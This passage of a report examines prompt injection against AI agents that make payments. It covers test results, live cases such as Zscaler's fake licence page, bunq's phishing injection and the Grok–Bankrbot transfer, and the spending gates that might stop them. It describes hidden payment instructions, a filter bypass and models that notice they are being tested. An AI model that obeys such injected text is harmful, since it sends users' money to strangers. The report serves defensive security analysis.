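Single attack attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. If the Opus 5 rate held for doctored bills, someone who sent a thousand of them to agents running that model could expect about two hijacks. The earlier loss calculation assumed a hijack rate of 5%, so at 0.2% the losses would be 25 times lower.

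Anthropic helped design this test and sells models that compete with the OpenAI and Meta models in the table, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. Other developers' own figures are harder to compare. In one outside test, repeated attempts raised the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's rules) on GPT-5.2 from 4.3% to 78.5%. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figures. The rates for Google's models below also come from outside tests.

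Whether an attack succeeds can depend more on the setting than on the model. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment after 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, the same model was hijacked on 17.8% of first attempts and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. VentureBeat also reports that an automated attacker that adapted to Opus 4.8 succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and that safeguards outside the model reduced this to 2.09%. Opus 4.8 may have done worse than Opus 4.6 in the coding environment because it faced a stronger attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 in a browser succeeded in 129 test scenarios.

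More recent models seem to have improved further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test included. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes similar progress in Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku's progress could matter more for payments, because companies tend to use cheaper models for large volumes of routine work, and Mellafe Zuvic found such models easier to hijack.

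Good results in tests may not carry over to real use. Outputs from Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 mentioned suspicion of being tested more often than those from other recent Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Professional attackers and competition entrants also still succeed. In a public competition run by Gray Swan, contestants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack an agent without its user noticing, and they succeeded against every model.

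### Hostile reviews in a test shop

An independent test on a simulated shopping site found far higher rates, though with models from 2025. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced StakeBench, in which the attacker can write only what an ordinary reviewer or seller could, such as reviews, ratings and product descriptions. They tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

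Thirteen of the attack templates were indirect injections. Each was run three times in each of 12 product categories, which gave $13 \times 12 \times 3 = 468$ attacked runs for each combination of agent and model. The attack success rate ranged from 41.67% to 68.59%. These rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because the attacks and tasks also differ.

StakeBench records who each attack harms. Attacks on users included unwanted purchases, changed orders and leaks of personal information, while attacks on sellers included distorted reviews, false cancellations and inflated orders. Attacks on sellers succeeded most often. Attacks on users succeeded in about half of runs but mostly left the user's own task intact, so a user who only checks that the right product was ordered could miss them.

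Purchases by browser agents are also harder for a gate to check. A transfer tool receives the payee and amount as separate values, but a browser agent buys something by clicking a button. To apply a spending limit, the gate has to work out what the click will buy and how much it will cost from a page that sellers partly write. An operator could instead enforce the limit at the card issuer, which sees the charge however the agent made it.

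### A live test with a wallet

The tests in *LivePI*, published in May 2026, were closer to real use. The researchers rented a server and installed OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands, read email and use a web browser. They gave it working email and chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They controlled all the accounts, but the messages and transactions were real.

The attacks had five goals: finding and emailing wallet keys, turning off the server's firewall, running an untrusted script, forwarding a summary of the inbox, and sending cryptocurrency. The researchers combined these goals with different hiding places and styles of attack to make 169 cases. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the researchers also checked effects such as sent emails and wallet transactions.

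| Where the attack was placed | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
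| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The researchers identified two recurring failures. The first was that agents trusted instructions from unverified members of a group chat. OpenClaw's default settings let anyone in the group address the agent, and its software gave their messages the same role tag as the owner's, so the model could hardly tell a stranger from the owner. Of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats. Without those cases, the attack success rate would have been 3 in 154, or about 2%, for Claude Opus 4.6, but still 20% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Correcting the tags might greatly help a model that already resists most other attacks, but the researchers didn't test this.

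In the second failure, agents followed harmful instructions mixed into a legitimate multi-step task. In the document tests, the user asked the agent to complete a to-do list in order, and the attacker had hidden an instruction in the list. This is close to the open to-do list that He and colleagues exclude from AttriGuard's protection. The attack is also hard to stop with any gate that relies on the user's request, because the user has asked for everything on the list.

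The defence had two layers. The first searched prompts for suspicious patterns, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, before the model read them. The second was a gate that checked tool calls against a set of rules and applied the strictest decision if several rules matched. Once the agent had accessed sensitive material, the gate could also require a person's approval before the agent sent anything out.

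With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% without the defence to zero with both layers. The researchers never tested the gate alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the check on tool calls. They also counted an attack as stopped if the gate referred the call to a person, who in real use would have to notice the attack and refuse the call.

They warn that they tailored the defence to the attacks in the test and don't claim general protection. They added seven rules to the gate's standard set for this test, covering wallet keys, firewall settings, email and other sensitive resources, but none compares a payee with an approved list. The attacker's transfer was only 0.0001 SOL, so a spending limit would not have caught it either. A gate can stop such a transfer by treating every use of the wallet as suspicious, but that would be little help to a company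 whose agent makes hundreds of genuine payments a day.

In 123 harmless tasks, the gate interrupted 1% of the 899 tool calls, sending eight to a person and blocking one. But the researchers note that their added rules did not cover many of the tools in these tasks, and that an agent with more sensitive tools might be interrupted more often. The tasks involved activities such as writing, research, coding and email, so the result is weak evidence of how often the gate would interrupt a genuine payment.

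### Payment requests hidden on live websites

Researchers have also found injections that strangers placed on public websites. Much of this evidence comes from security companies that sell protection against such attacks and so have a reason to make the threat look serious.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation page for a Python library. The page was designed to rank highly when developers, or their agents, searched for help with an error. In text hidden from human visitors, the attacker told agents that they needed a $3 developer licence, payable through Stripe, or could send about 0.0012 ETH. Human visitors also saw a request for payment. The same person or group had ten code repositories linked to similar sites.

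Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and tested the page on 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. The agent made the payment with four of them: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a count of models, not an attack success rate like those above. Zscaler set no spending limits in order to measure the greatest possible exposure.

A spending limit might not have helped. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that he suspects the attackers chose amounts of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay well within agents' usual spending limits. Low prices also make a fake licence more believable to people, so the attackers may have chosen them for that reason. Either way, a $3 payment would pass a $200 cap. A rule that allows only approved payees would block it, but would also block payment for a genuine licence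 from a new supplier.

Zscaler also found a site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also gave them the official site. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in another. A verified payee list works on the same principle, since a false account is much easier to recognise next to the correct one.

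Another security company, Forcepoint, searched the web for phrases common in prompt injections. Sewani describes ten examples in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. One gave an agent a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and the steps to complete the payment. Another directed agents to a Stripe donation link. Sewani doesn't report that any agent paid.

The $5,000 request is easier for a gate to stop, because the same $200 cap would block it. Sewani considers the exact amount and steps a sign that the text was meant for immediate use rather than as a test. That is plausible, but not all ten injections were attempted thefts. Some look more like jokes or protests than crimes. One told the AI to write a poem about corn, and another told it to keep inserting the word "cows".

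### A transfer that needed no payment call

In April 2026, the security company Blue41 described an attack on the AI assistant of bunq, a Dutch online bank. The account comes from the company that found the flaw and sells a way to detect such attacks. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, explain how the demonstration worked:

1. The tester sent the victim €0.02 and put an injection in the payment's description.
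2. The victim asked the assistant to show recent transactions.
3. The assistant retrieved the transactions, including the description.
4. It showed the victim a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

The assistant made no payment, so a check on payments would have had nothing to block. A check on every tool call would have applied only to a request for the user's own transactions, which the user had asked to see. The theft would come later, if the user gave their login details to the attacker, who could use them without the agent.

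The assistant already had filters for malicious text, but the injection resembled an ordinary payment description and got past them. Blue41 and bunq discussed remedies that included withholding descriptions from the assistant when it doesn't need them and restricting the links it can show. These remedies control what the model reads and what the user sees, and a check on tool calls covers neither. Blue41 says it confirmed that bunq's changes fixed the problem. The attack was a controlled demonstration, and Vissers and Van hamme report no attack on a real customer.

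The demonstration also suggests that an attacker could cheaply get around a rule that accepts any payee in the account's history. Yu and colleagues warned that an unsolicited payment might make a stranger look like a known counterparty. If a bank's gate counted incoming payments, the same two cents could deliver an injection and help the attacker's account pass the rule. A safer rule would count only accounts that the user has deliberately paid before.

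### Two transfers of real money

Unlike in the website cases, cryptocurrency moved in the incident involving Grok and Bankrbot. Grok is xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot is an automated service that makes cryptocurrency transactions on request. Someone got Grok to produce a message that Bankrbot treated as an instruction, and about $150,000 in cryptocurrency left a wallet linked to Grok.

Bankrbot had authority to move the money and accepted instructions from Grok's account, so the message would have passed a check on its sender. But the request came from a stranger and Grok relayed it, which makes this another case of a confused deputy. To trace the request back to the stranger, Bankrbot would have needed access to the text Grok had processed before writing the message.

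Simpler rules could have stopped the transfer without that history. If the wallet had been allowed to pay only approved addresses, and the recipient's wasn't one of them, the gate would have refused. A cap of $200 would have blocked a single transfer of $150,000, and a daily limit of $500 would have restricted a series of smaller ones. If the chatbot had no regular reason to pay anyone, transfers could have been turned off altogether. These rules would have had to apply in Bankrbot or the wallet itself, because a check on Grok's tools might not have treated a message as a payment.

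Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet, also lost money in a transfer that attracted attention. Reports described the transfer as the agent's error, so it shouldn't be counted as a successful prompt injection. It still supports the case for gates, because a gate checks the proposed transfer and not the reason for it. A limit on amounts would have been just as useful here as against an attack.

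### What the public record leaves out

Finding an injection, seeing an agent pay and confirming a loss are three different things, and reports sometimes run them together:

| Case | Injection found or used | Payment made by an agent | Loss to a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zscaler's fake licence page | On a live website | Only in Zscaler's sandbox | None confirmed |
| Forcepoint's $5,000 request | On a live website | None reported | None confirmed |
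| bunq | In a controlled demonstration | None needed | None reported |
| Grok and Bankrbot | In a real attack | About $150,000 | Up to the amount transferred, less anything returned |
| Lobstar Wilde | None reported | A real transfer | Reported as an error, not an attack |

The OECD's incident database lists the Zscaler case as *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026). According to the entry's AI-generated summary, the attacks caused financial losses, but Zscaler confirmed none in its own report. The attackers' wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler thinks those payments may have come from earlier attacks. Someone counting incidents from the database could therefore record a theft that nobody has established.

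Real losses may also go unreported. A company that loses money to an injected payment has little reason to announce it and may not realise that an injection was the cause. If the bill looked genuine and the agent's reply mentioned only the user's task, the payment could be mistaken for ordinary fraud or a bookkeeping error. Cryptocurrency cases may be overrepresented because anyone can see transfers on a public blockchain, whereas only the banks and account holders involved can see a bank transfer.

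Searches of the web for injections miss many of the places where payment agents find text. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google's researchers searched a collection of 2 to 3 billion web pages a month but concentrated on static sites and left out social media. Such a search can't reach private invoices, support tickets or the descriptions of bank transfers. Both Google and Forcepoint looked for known patterns, so they were more likely to find crude injections than text like the payment description that got past bunq's filters. They also had to separate attacks from the many articles that quote the same phrases to explain how the attacks work.

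Even a user who suspects an attack may struggle to prove it. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, point out that the evidence may be in logs held by the agent's provider, the same company the user wants compensation from. They propose that providers set money aside to cover violations of specific promises, such as paying only merchants on an approved list or keeping each payment within a cap. Signed records of tool calls would let a verifier detect later changes to the log.

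In tests on three benchmarks, their system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when the agent also recorded permissions and security-relevant actions in a structured form. Both versions wrongly flagged about 7% of the runs that contained no violation. The method would help show that an agent broke a payment rule, but it would not give the user a claim if the injection complied with the policy, because no such rule would have been broken.

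The largest gap in the evidence on gates is that nobody publishes how many attacks they stop in real use. A blocked transfer leaves no loss to report, and an operator may not investigate it. The number of refusals wouldn't be enough, because gates also stop harmless calls, as the gate in *LivePI* did nine times in its ordinary tasks. A useful record would give the number of calls checked, the number refused and, for at least a sample of both allowed and refused calls, whether the request came from the user, a mistake or a stranger's text. The sample must include allowed calls because injections that comply with the gate's policy would be among them.
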